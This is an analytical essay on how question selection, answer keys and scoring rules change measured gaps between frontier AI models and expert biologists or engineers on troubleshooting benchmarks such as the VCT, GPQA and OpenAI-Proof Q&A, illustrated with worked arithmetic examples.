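SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a test of AI agents, which are models that can use software to carry out a task. The agents consistently matched or outperformed PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but their results were more mixed on tasks that required biological creativity. This pattern suggests that models depend heavily on what people have written down. It is only indirect evidence about troubleshooting, because the tasks involved design and programming rather than finding faults.

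My best guess is that the models' lead on the VCT comes from wide recall and an ability to apply it to a described case. I am much less certain how they would compare with experts on a fault that no text describes.

### Rare faults and practice-weighted scores

A search filter also tends to remove common faults, because thousands of people have met them and many have posted the solution. But some everyday faults are never described online, and some rare ones have a paper about them. The contributors' choices probably also favoured rare faults. According to AI Frontiers, "niche but practical issues" from the experts' own experiments inspired many of the VCT's questions.

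Favouring rare faults can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose common faults account for 80% of real failures and rare ones for 20%. An expert solves 85% of the common faults and 20% of the rare ones, while a model solves 75% of the common faults and 45% of the rare ones. The *practice-weighted score* weights each kind of fault by how often it occurs in real work.

| | Expert | Model | Model lead |
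|---|---|---|---|
| Common faults | 85% | 75% | −10 points |
| Rare faults | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Practice-weighted (20% rare) | 72% | 69% | −3 points |
| Test with 90% rare faults | 26.5% | 48% | 21.5 points |

The expert's practice-weighted score is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 20 = 72, and the model's is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69. On the test, the expert scores 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 20 = 26.5 and the model scores 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 45 = 48. The model trails by 3 points in practice and leads by 21.5 on the test, although neither's ability to solve either kind of fault has changed.

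The selection effect depends on how far the test's mix of faults differs from real work and on how much the lead differs between rare and common faults:

selection effect = (rare share of the test − rare share of real work) × (lead on rare faults − lead on common faults)

The model leads experts by 25 points on rare faults and trails them by 10 on other faults, so raising the share of rare faults from 20% to 90% increases its measured lead by (0.9 − 0.2) × (25 − (−10)) = 24.5 points. The model comes out ahead on any test where rare faults make up more than about 29% of the questions. Testing a new group of experts would not correct this, because experts with the same skills would also score 26.5% on the test.

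A test maker can also reasonably weight faults by the time they waste as well as by how often they occur. A common fault might lose a laboratory ten minutes and a rare one several weeks. If each rare fault wastes three times as much time as a common one, rare faults account for 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 43%, of the total time lost, and the model leads by 5 points. In this example, the expert stays ahead only if a rare fault wastes less than 1.6 times as much time as a common one. The right weights depend on the purpose of the test, and a test maker who wants to know which adviser saves more time should say so and weight by time.

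Test makers can sometimes correct the mix afterwards by giving common items more weight. They need a record of how often each fault occurs and enough common items to score reliably. If a test the size of the VCT had 10% common faults, about 32 items would carry 80% of the weight. The model's 75% on those items would have a standard error of nearly 8 points, so its practice-weighted score would be uncertain by about 6 points, twice the 3-point gap in the example. Reweighting would be impossible if the search filter had removed every common fault.

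### Rare facts are harder for models too

The example assumes that the model handles rare faults better than the expert does. This is doubtful because language models learn from text, and little of that text covers rare facts.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For a question about where Dante was born, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

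To check whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, which the model mostly got wrong anyway.

People showed the opposite trend on another set of questions. Their accuracy was highest for the facts covered by the fewest documents, but they could read the background text. Rarity therefore need not lower people's accuracy when they have the right page. A search filter keeps the rare facts for which that page is hard to find, so people lose this advantage on the questions that remain.

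Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to match people on rare facts. Newer models have improved in other ways. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested had stored 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts, meaning they could supply a fact when given the text that originally preceded it. The models had more trouble recalling stored facts in answer to a plain question, especially rare facts. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Reasoning before answering added 11.3 percentage points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones, narrowing the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

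Even a fact on a little-read Wikipedia page is far better documented than most practical laboratory knowledge, so the gap could be wider for rare faults. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that models persistently fail on rare and specialised knowledge, even though their average performance has improved.

Letting a model look things up doesn't always help. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about images by searching a collection of reference text. It answered 74.3% of questions correctly when the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% when it had fewer than 100. In about a quarter of the failures that the researchers examined, the collection didn't contain the subject.

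Some test makers now choose rare items to make tests harder for models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) observes that leading models increasingly agree on common facts, and searches for little-known ones as a tougher test of their memory. Choosing rare items could therefore shrink a model's lead. In the worked example, the expert's score falls by 65 points from common to rare faults, and the model's falls by 30. If the model's score also fell by 65 points, the model would solve 10% of the rare faults and trail the expert by 10 points whatever the mix of common and rare faults. If it fell further, a test full of rare faults would understate how well the model compares with experts in everyday work.

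SecureBio's own tests, which range from standard laboratory methods to knowledge that few specialists have, allow a rough comparison of how far model and expert scores fall. SecureBio reports the scores of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The expert scores on the molecular biology and human pathogen tests come from Zhang and colleagues, and the expert score on World Class Biology comes from Mueller's part of the post on Donoughe's departure.

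| Test | Subject | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods essential to any molecular biology laboratory | 32.5% | 56.2% | 24 points |
| VCT | Practical virology | 22.1% | 52.0% | 30 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with selected human pathogens | 31.0% | 64.7% | 34 points |
| World Class Biology | Knowledge that only a handful of experts have | under 15% | 53.2% | over 38 points |

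Between the first row and the last, the experts' score falls by more than half, while the model's falls by 3 points. This suggests that in biology, rarity lowers experts' scores more than models'. The comparison is loose, though, because World Class Biology requires written answers, which examiners mark against a list of criteria, while the other three use lists of statements. Many experts also answered only some of the questions. And SecureBio designed World Class Biology to be exceptionally hard for people, so part of the fall in the experts' score may come from choosing difficult questions rather than rare ones.

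### Breadth against specialisation

Experts probably lose so many marks on rare questions because each specialises in a few techniques, whereas a model is trained on text about the whole field. On a test that covers the whole field, a model that is moderately good at every technique can outscore every expert.

SecureBio reduced this problem by matching the questions to each virologist's declared expertise, but the models still led. Cai reports that even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did as well as the median virologist working within their own narrow area.

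But a declared area can still be much wider than the work a person does every week. Suppose centrifugal pumps come in ten common designs, and an engineer who declares expertise in them maintains only three. She solves 60% of the faults in those three designs and 15% of the faults in the other seven. If the questions cover all ten equally, she scores 28.5%. A model that solves 45% of the faults in every design leads her by 16.5 points, even though the questions match her declared area. On the three designs she maintains, she leads the model by 15 points.

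Her practice-weighted score would be close to 60%, because nearly all the faults she meets at work are in those three pumps. A newcomer who looks after all ten would get better advice from the model than from her. Both comparisons are fair, but they measure different things, and the VCT's matched subsets probably fall somewhere between them.

Self-declaration can also go wrong if experts claim too much. Donoughe says that scientists generally overestimate their own abilities, and a virologist who lists a technique last used as a student will receive questions on it. A test maker could ask the experts how often they had used each technique in the past year, then compare scores on the techniques they used often with scores on those they used rarely. If the models' lead almost disappeared on techniques that the experts used every week, breadth would explain most of the lead.

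Even with better matching, the test would still compare a model with one person at a time. If the engineer's workshop employed enough people to cover all ten pump designs and gave each fault to someone who knew that design, it would solve 60% of the faults and beat the model by 15 points. The VCT's scores can't show how models would compare with a laboratory that assigns problems this way.

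## Answer keys set by expert agreement

The VCT compares models with individual virologists, but several virologists set each correct answer. A VCT score therefore measures how often a model or virologist agrees with a small group of experts. The group is usually right, but its errors can change the models' measured lead even when the questions are a perfect sample of real faults.

### When no experiment settles the answer

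Troubleshooting test questions seldom come with proof that an answer works, whereas an engineer who replaces a worn bearing finds out within minutes whether the pump still rattles. The question's writer may remember what fixed the problem, but the reviewers have only a written description and can't rerun the failed experiment. If a PCR gives faint bands, one biologist might add more DNA and another might lower the temperature of one step. Either could work, but a *consensus key*, an answer key set by agreement among several experts, may count only one of them as correct.

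How the experts come to agree also matters. A reviewer who sees a proposed answer only has to find it reasonable, which is easier than thinking of it. Reviewers might all approve "add more DNA" even though half of them would have changed the temperature first, and a new expert who chooses the temperature would then lose the mark. SecureBio's reviewers verified the VCT's answers, but SecureBio doesn't say whether they first answered the questions themselves.

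SecureBio describes each VCT scenario as a few virologists' consensus on the right way to solve a problem. It thinks models match this consensus more often than individual experts do because the models' training text contains much of it, so they pass on "the wisdom of the crowd". This is plausible, but VCT scores can't confirm it, because a model that was better at diagnosis would also agree with the answer key more often.

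### Why a crowd beats its members

Suppose engineers have to decide whether a fault lies in a pump's motor or its bearings. Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and three of them vote. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

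Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

| Engineers voting | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% |
| 5 | 68.3% |
| 9 | 73.3% |

The larger group does better only because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, which requires the mistakes to be independent. If three engineers who learned from the same teacher are each right 60% of the time and always give the same answer, their majority is also right 60% of the time. On a two-way choice, each voter must also be right more than half the time. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine would be right 26.7% of the time, so a larger panel makes the key worse on a question that misleads most experts.

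Suppose a panel of three such engineers sets the key by majority vote, so the key is right 64.8% of the time. A new engineer agrees with it when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.6 × 0.648 + 0.4 × 0.352 = 53.0% of the time. The table compares this engineer with two imaginary models.

| Who answers | Actually right | Agrees with the key |
|---|---|---|
| New engineer | 60% | 53.0% |
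| Model as good as a vote of nine, whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's | 73.3% | 56.9% |
| Model that always gives the panel's verdict | 64.8% | 100% |

The first model is 13 points better than the engineer, but its measured lead is only about 4 points. The second is about 5 points better, but its measured lead is 47 points. When the answer key is unreliable, the test understates a model's skill if the model makes different mistakes from the panel, and overstates it if the model makes the same ones.

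The VCT's key should be far more reliable than this one, because the question writers drew on their own laboratory work and reviewers could correct or reject what they wrote. Both distortions should therefore be much smaller, though it is harder to say which is larger. Models and virologists have read much of the same literature, so they probably share some misconceptions. But OpenAI describes the SecureBio questions it uses as fully held out, meaning kept out of the models' training, so a model should not have been able to learn the panel's actual verdicts.

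### One expert or a group

Whether a model should be compared with one expert or several depends on who would otherwise give the advice. A student with a single supervisor needs a comparison with that supervisor, while a laboratory that discusses failed experiments at a weekly meeting needs one with the group's joint advice.

Comparing models with a group of experts is also arguably fairer, because several people wrote, checked and edited each VCT answer, while the baseline virologists had to reproduce it alone. Pooling experts' answers can raise their score substantially. On ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting faulty laboratory protocols, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a consensus score of 54% for experts and a median score of 42%.

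The opposing argument is that someone who asks a model for help is consulting one adviser, and it matters little to them that the adviser learned from thousands of people. Experts learned from other people too. On these terms, comparing the model with individual experts is valid, as long as nobody reads "better than 94% of virologists" as "better than virologists working together".

### Wrong keys and the accuracy ceiling

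A consensus key can also be wrong. The GPQA project, which produced a set of difficult expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry, tried to estimate how often this happens. David Rein, who led the project, explains the method in a post on a blog hosted by New York University.

Expert validators answered questions that others in their field had written. On the full pool, before any filtering, they gave the writer's answer 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions might have been flawed. But the questions were hard, and some validators made mistakes. Rein and his colleagues read all the validators' comments and found that in 25% of the disagreements, the validator admitted or described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement adds about 9 points (0.25 × 35) and brings the figure to 74%.

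Rein treats 74% as a ceiling on what the full pool can measure. A higher score reflects more scientific knowledge up to that point, as long as models master the sound questions before they start matching the key on flawed ones. He argues that gains beyond that point come increasingly from "predicting the mistakes question writers are making".

Models can choose the answer a question's writer wanted even when the writer has made a mistake, because mistakes often follow a pattern. One GPQA question on quantum computing contained a faulty formula. An expert validator admitted making a careless mistake on it but agreed with the writer's answer, and said a solver could have found it by checking which options met certain basic conditions. A physicist who later contacted Rein could also tell that the writer's answer was right despite the error. In troubleshooting, a writer might wrongly believe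 that faint PCR bands always mean too little DNA. A model trained on many forum posts that repeat this claim would choose the writer's answer, while a careful expert might not.

The 74% ceiling is only approximate, because validators can get a sound question wrong without noticing. If 90% of the questions were sound, and validators matched the writer's answer on 79% of those and 30% of the flawed ones, agreement would still be about 74% (0.9 × 79 + 0.1 × 30), but the true ceiling would be nearer 90%. A model can also score above the ceiling by guessing. If 26% of four-option questions were flawed, blind guessing on them would add an average of 6.5 points to the score of a model that solved all the rest. Rein himself accepts scores above the ceiling as evidence of skill when they come from GPQA Diamond, a subset that keeps only questions on which the experts largely agreed.

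More checking would make keys more reliable, but it is expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting Rein's salary, and its experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Each question had only two expert validators, and Rein allows 15 minutes for each in his rough breakdown of the cost. He adds that people with the deepest expertise usually have good jobs already and aren't looking for extra income.

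Rein's main point is that a test with some wrong answers is still useful, and arithmetic supports him on the model lead. Wrong keys can create a false lead only on the questions they affect. If 10% of the keys were wrong, and a model matched 60% of those while experts matched 20%, the wrong keys would add 4 points to the lead (0.1 × 40). At most, if the model matched all of them and the experts none, they would add 10 points. For wrong keys to explain all of o3's apparent 21.7-point lead on the VCT, more than a fifth of the answers would have to be wrong, even if o3 matched every wrong answer and the virologists matched none. That is very unlikely for a test that went through peer review.

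The measured lead may even be too small, given the cases in which models consistently disagreed with the VCT's key. If the models are right, the key lowers their scores, but only slightly. Each of the 322 questions is worth about 0.3 points, so five such cases would lower a score by about 1.6 points. But agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, because they learned from similar text and can share a mistake as easily as experts can. Carrying out the disputed procedure both ways would settle some of these cases. SecureBio says the cases raise the wider problem of how to measure models on subjects where expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick".

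### How strict scoring enlarges the lead

The way a test awards marks can also enlarge the lead. This is easy to mistake for a selection effect because both can leave experts with very low scores. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also gives VCT results in the multiple-response format, and SecureBio doesn't mention partial credit when describing such tests. Someone guessing blindly would score about 50% if each correctly judged statement earned a mark, so the virologists' average of 22.1% makes sense only if they had to judge every statement in a question correctly to earn credit.

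Suppose a question has five statements and counts as correct only if all five are judged correctly. An expert judges each statement correctly 75% of the time and a model 85% of the time, and mistakes on different statements are independent. The expert then gets the whole question right 0.75⁵ = 23.7% of the time and the model 0.85⁵ = 44.4% of the time. The model's lead is 10 percentage points per statement but almost 21 points per question.

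| Statements per question | Expert | Model | Model lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 85% | 10 points |
| 4 | 31.6% | 52.2% | 20.6 points |
| 5 | 23.7% | 44.4% | 20.7 points |
| 10 | 5.6% | 19.7% | 14.1 points |

With ten statements, both scores are so low that the lead in points starts to shrink, although the model succeeds 3.5 times as often as the expert. Strict scoring can make the lead smaller than it is on individual statements. If the expert judged 50% of statements correctly and the model 60%, their scores on five-statement questions would be 3.1% and 7.8%, and the lead would fall from 10 points to under 5.

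The effect of strict scoring is not a selection effect, because the test contains the same questions however they are marked. Strict scoring would enlarge the lead in the same way on a random sample of faults, and neither collecting a new baseline nor restoring the discarded questions would remove the effect. It is also much easier to measure, because the test maker can mark the existing answers again, statement by statement, and compare the lead under each scoring method. A selection effect can be measured only with scores on questions outside the test.

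The published VCT scores allow a rough estimate of accuracy per statement without the individual answers. If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, the virologists' 22.1% would mean they judged about 74% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% would mean about 85%. o3's lead per statement would be about 11 points, half its lead per question.

Mistakes may well not be independent, though. At the other extreme, a test-taker either knows a technique and judges all five statements correctly, or doesn't know it and guesses on all five. The virologists would then know the answers to about 20% of the questions and o3 to about 42%. They would judge 60% and 71% of statements correctly, again an 11-point lead for o3. Strict scoring therefore seems to roughly double o3's lead in percentage points, though the exact factor is uncertain because real VCT questions have between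 4 and 10 statements.

Meta's results on another test fit this pattern. Four models answered 200 biology questions with one correct answer and 100 with several. Their scores ranged from 69.5% to 76.5% on the first set and from 28.7% to 42.2% on the second, so the gap between the best and worst model grew from 7 points to 13.5. The scoring rule may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets contain different questions and the margins of error are about 5 to 9 points.

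Scoring whole questions strictly is right if a user would follow all of the advice, because an adviser who names the right cause but also recommends a step that ruins the sample hasn't solved the problem. If the user would check each suggestion before acting on it, the lead per statement is more informative.

The scoring rule also affects how much experts would gain by voting as a group. Suppose three experts vote on each statement, and each is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. The majority would judge 84.4% of statements correctly and get 42.8% of five-statement questions entirely right, slightly below the model's 44.4%. With five experts, the majority would get 57.9% of these questions entirely right, more than the model.

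Voting would not improve scores if experts either know a technique or guess. Three experts who each know 20% of the answers would score about 21% by voting, slightly less than one expert would score alone by guessing the rest, because the two who are guessing often outvote the one who knows. If they talked first and followed whoever knew the answer, they would score about 50%. A study of how groups perform on the VCT could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the experts vote or discuss the questions.

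### Two baselines for 350 questions

OpenAI has published two different human baselines for what it describes as a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. Its August 2025 report on the gpt-oss models gave an average human baseline of 40%. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave a median expert baseline of 22.1%, with no explanation for the difference. OpenAI repeated the lower figure in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5.

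The likely reason appears in the system card for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. OpenAI says there that its earlier cards used a single-select version of the test, in which the answerer picks one option. SecureBio had since produced a harder multi-select version and recommended that OpenAI report that one instead. OpenAI doesn't mention the 40% baseline in that passage, so the connection is an inference.

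The change of format could account for nearly the whole drop in the experts' scores without any change in their knowledge. If experts knew the answers to 20% of the questions and guessed the rest, they would score 20 + 80/4 = 40% on single-select questions with four options, and 20 + 80/32 = 22.5% on multi-select questions with five statements. OpenAI doesn't give the number of options in the old version, so four is an assumption.

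The two figures differ in other ways that probably matter less. One is an average and the other a median, although SecureBio itself calls 22.1% an average. SecureBio also obtained that figure on the final set of 322 questions, not 350. OpenAI notes in an appendix to the gpt-oss report that it also ran the 322-question version, after outside reviewers recommended changes to its tests.

Comparing a model with the wrong baseline badly distorts its lead. On the multi-select version, o3 scored 43.8%, which is about 22 points above the matching baseline but only about 4 points above the single-select baseline of 40%. The format affects the lead even with the right baseline for each version. If o3 knows 42% of the answers and guesses the rest, it would score about 56% on the single-select version and lead the experts by about 16 points, roughly 5 fewer than on the multi-select version of the same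 questions.

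## Filters that favour experts or handicap models

Most of the filters described so far tend to widen the models' lead. Others shrink it or turn it negative, because they lower the model's score more than the experts' or raise the experts' score more than the model's. Anyone comparing models with experts therefore has to work out which way each filter shifts the lead.

### Keeping questions that experts answered correctly

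The filter for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, favours experts. It keeps a question if both expert validators gave the writer's answer, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. This rule is useful because it should remove many questions with wrong or ambiguous answer keys, but it also selects for questions that the validators found easy or guessed correctly.

The 200-item pool from the section on expert mistakes shows how large the effect can be. Experts solve 80% of the items in its easier half and 40% in its harder half. The two validators both solve 80 items, 64 of them easier, and only one validator solves another 80, of which 32 are easier and 48 harder. If a quarter of the wrong answers on those split items are demonstrable slips, the test maker keeps 20 of them too. The finished test then has 100 items, 72 of them from the easier half.

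| | Full pool | Kept items |
|---|---|---|
| Validators' own answers | 60% | 90% |
| Fresh experts | 60% | 69% |
| Model as good as the experts on every item | 60% | 69% |
| Model that solves 60% of both halves | 60% | 60% |

The model that equals the experts on every item appears to trail the validators by 21 points. The whole gap is regression to the mean, this time in the experts' favour. The last model also matches the experts on the full pool, yet it trails even fresh experts by 9 points on the test, because the filter kept items that are easier for people but not for this model.

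The validators' accuracy on the real Diamond set is usually quoted as 81.3%. On every kept question, at least one of the two validators was right, so their accuracy could not have been lower than 50%, however little they knew. An accuracy of 81.3% means both were right on about 63% of the kept questions.

OpenAI later recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and its *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which introduced the model o1, reports that o1 was the first model to beat them. A news report quoted in Human Progress' *In Awe Scientists Impressed by Latest ChatGPT Model o1* puts the experts' score at just under 70% and o1's at 78%. On the same questions, o1 therefore scored about 3 points below the validators and about 8 points above the recruited experts.

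Luck probably explains part of the 11-point gap between the two groups of experts. The validators also answered questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's experts may have been less closely matched to the questions or had less time or motivation. A few flawed questions could also have contributed, if a validator happened to agree with the writer's mistake and OpenAI's experts did not. The average scores alone can't show how much each cause contributed.

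The recruited experts are still the better baseline, because their answers were not used to select the Diamond questions. Diamond may also understate o1's lead on GPQA as a whole. If the recruited experts would have matched the validators' 65% on the full pool, then Diamond is roughly 5 points easier for them. With β between 0 and 1, o1's lead on the full pool would then be between 8 and 13 points.

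### Removing questions that models can answer

A test that every model passes can't distinguish between models, so test makers often drop questions that current models get right. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, was created because models were scoring above 90% on popular older tests. Its makers tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. This filter partly explains the low scores of the first models tested. Each question's author knew the answer, so at least one person could answer each question that the models had got wrong.

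One part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, was built in the same way. According to *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024), TruthfulQA's makers discarded every candidate question that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly and labelled the rest "adversarial". They then wrote further questions inspired by these, but did not filter them. Two models from the GPT-3 family did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. The two parts may differ in other ways, but a filter built on GPT-3's mistakes would produce this result.

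Haimes and colleagues wanted to write new questions that matched the originals closely enough to serve as a second version of the test. They had to omit the adversarial filtering because the version of GPT-3 used for it is no longer available. The same problem will affect any test filtered against a commercial model that its developer later withdraws.

An older experiment shows how much the choice of filtering model matters. Phang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each item, dropped the items that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated this until few such items remained. They did this with 18 models as the filter. In one of their tests, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on it before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models,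 none scored more than 45%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

The models' rankings also changed with the choice of filter, even among models unrelated to the filter. This may be partly because the scores had narrowed to a range of about 10 points, where a handful of items can reverse the order of two models. On two tests of common sense, where filtering lowered scores less, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

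Phang and colleagues also looked at a test whose questions people had written to fool a particular model. In the rounds aimed at RoBERTa-Large, that model scored well below chance and most others scored at chance. Only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, did better. All these models date from 2021 or earlier and are tiny by current standards. But simple arithmetic would also lead us to expect a filter to hurt its own model most, and stronger, newer models least.

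### Why the handicap fades

Suppose a test maker tests Model A on 100 pump faults and keeps the 40 it fails to solve. Engineers solve 60 of the 100 faults but only 20 of the 40, because some faults are hard for everyone. Models B and C come out later.

| | Score on all 100 | Score on the 40 kept | Lead on all 100 | Lead on the 40 kept | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0% | 0 points | −50 points | −50 points |
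| Model B | 75% | 50% | 15 points | 0 points | −15 points |
| Model C | 90% | 85% | 30 points | 35 points | +5 points |
| A perfect model | 100% | 100% | 40 points | 50 points | +10 points |

Some of Model A's failures were bad luck, so it would probably solve a few of the 40 faults on a second attempt. Model B does better partly because it makes different mistakes than Model A. Model C solves nearly everything, so its score can't differ much between the two sets.

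The engineers' score, however, stays 10 points lower on the kept faults (50%) than on the full pool (60%), whichever model they are compared with. Once a model is good enough that the filter lowers its score by less than 10 points, the filter widens the model's lead, even though it was designed to make the test harder for models. How soon that happens depends on how long later models share Model A's weaknesses, which may be a while if they learn from similar text.

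Such a test also exaggerates progress. From Model A to Model C, the score on all 100 faults rises by 30 points, while the score on the kept faults rises by 85 points.

Scores on a published test can also recover because the questions end up in training data. Haimes and colleagues compared 20 models' scores on part of TruthfulQA's unfiltered section with their scores on new questions that passed four statistical tests of similarity to the originals. Some models scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. A later model's good result on an old filtered test could come from a mix of real improvement, a weaker handicap from the filter and leaked questions.

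OpenAI still runs some of its safety tests on difficult conversations based on cases that existing models handled badly, and it warns in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also replayed a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations with the new model, which allows a rough comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy on sexual content in about 5% of the difficult cases, while OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.07% in ordinary use. Much of that difference must come from subject matter, since most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with sex.

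For a test of gender bias, OpenAI chose prompts that it considers ten times as difficult as normal ones, and it divides the measured bias by ten to correct for this selection. The correction is only as accurate as that estimate of difficulty, and the same factor may not suit a later model, because the selection handicaps different models by different amounts.

### Hazardous topics and refusals

Choosing questions by topic can lower a model's score if the topic is dangerous enough that the model refuses questions it could answer correctly. A model might refuse a question about a hazardous pathogen, for example, but is unlikely to refuse one about soil DNA.

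OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored lower than earlier models on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting because it refused more often. OpenAI built the test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and the questions cover the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among PhD experts, but no higher than the experts' consensus score of 80%. Counting every refusal as correct would have raised its score to 83.3%.

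Refusals therefore account for between 3 and 20 points, and how the test maker counts them determines whether the model appears to trail or lead the experts' consensus. Counting them all as correct is too generous, because the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. A better solution is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. That would remove the handicap, but the results would be a poorer guide to what ordinary users can get from the model.

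### Choosing faults that an expert team solved

Some tests use faults that experts are known to have solved. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consisted of 20 problems from OpenAI's research and engineering, such as an unexplained drop in a model's performance or a subtle programming bug. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day and taken a team more than a day to solve. The model being tested received the code and the files from the original runs, and had to diagnose and explain the problem.

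In December 2025, OpenAI reported a top score of 8%, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists a top score of 8.33%, from GPT-5.2-Codex. Its April card for GPT-5.5 compares three models and lists a top score of 5.8%, from GPT-5.3-Codex. The decline means little, because each problem is worth 5 percentage points and the gap between 8.33% and 5.8% is about half a problem.

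OpenAI didn't publish an expert score for comparison. Its teams had solved all 20 problems, but a problem whose cause nobody found could not have entered the test, because it would have no answer key. Treating the teams' record as an expert score of 100% would give a model lead of about −92 points, but the choice of problems guarantees that expert score.

Suppose 30 pumps fail in a factory. The engineers find the cause in 20 cases and replace the other 10 pumps without finding it. A model finds the cause in 2 of the 20 cases and 3 of the 10. On a test made from the 20 solved cases, the engineers score 100%, so no model can outscore them. This model scores 10%, which gives it a lead of −90 points. Over all 30 failures, the engineers score 67% and the model 17%, a lead of −50 points. The selection effect is therefore −40 points.

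The requirement that each problem took a team more than a day tends to favour models instead. It selects problems that experts can't solve quickly, so a new engineer with one hour and the same files might solve very few. On the same 20 problems, models could trail experts who have several days but lead experts who have one hour. The VCT largely avoids this difficulty because its baseline comes from experts newly tested on its questions.

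In July 2026, OpenAI dropped the test because a review found that some problems could not be solved under test conditions. The original teams may have used information missing from the saved files, or run new experiments. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems were affected, but the unsolvable ones can't easily explain the low scores. Even if half of the 20 problems had been impossible, an overall score of 8.33% would mean about 17% on the other 10.

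Models can also score well on a test where experts are guaranteed 100%. In OpenAI's Monorepo-Bench, models had to reproduce changes to a large internal code repository, and their results were marked with hidden tests. People had presumably already made those changes successfully, but models scored so close to the maximum that OpenAI retired the benchmark in the same month.

OpenAI's newer debugging test uses 41 real bugs from its research, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. In April 2026, OpenAI reported a median score of 50.5% for GPT-5.5 on this test and, in the same document, a best result of 5.8% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Three months later, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 on the debugging test.

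Both tests contain faults that OpenAI's researchers had solved, so selecting solved faults can't explain a difference of about 45 points between the tests. The newer test includes bugs that took people only hours to solve, and GPT-5.5 was less reliable on those that took longer. The unsolvable problems in the older test and differences in marking may also have contributed.

### The direction of each filter

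Many tests combine filters that work in opposite directions. In GPQA, for example, three non-experts also tried each question using web search, so the rule that favours experts may operate alongside a filter that works against them.

The table below compares each filter with an unfiltered set of questions. It assumes that questions hard for experts are also somewhat hard for models (β between 0 and 1), and that the baseline is fresh unless noted otherwise.

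| Filter | Expert score | Model score | Model lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep questions that experts missed | Falls, and falls further if the validators' own answers are the baseline | Falls less | Widens |
| Remove searchable questions | Falls if experts may search | Usually falls less | Usually widens |
| Favour rare faults | Falls | Falls, by more or less than the experts' score | Could go either way, but probably widens in biology |
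| Keep questions that experts answered correctly | Rises, and rises further if the validators' own answers are the baseline | Rises less | Narrows |
| Remove questions that current models answer | Falls somewhat | Falls steeply for the filtering model and its relatives, and little for much stronger models | Narrows at first and may widen for later models |
| Choose hazardous topics and test models that refuse | Changes little | Falls | Narrows |
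| Keep slow faults that an expert team solved | 100% if the team's own solutions are the baseline, but low for new experts with little time | Probably falls | Zero or below against the team, and possibly positive against new experts |

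## How the lead changes from one question set to another

If filters for rare and unsearchable faults produced most of the models' lead, the lead should shrink or disappear on tests made of common faults. Published results allow a rough check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one model's scores on four troubleshooting tests, including the VCT, that use different kinds of questions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, adds a test on common laboratory problems. Its results cover models released up to October 2025.

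In the table, an expert at the 80th percentile outscored about 80% of the experts tested. Refusals count as wrong answers in Astra's scores.

| Test | Source of the faults | Selection | Answer format | Expert score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virologists' own laboratory work | Hard to answer by searching; peer review | Every true statement in a list | 22.1% (average) | 55.8% (Astra) |
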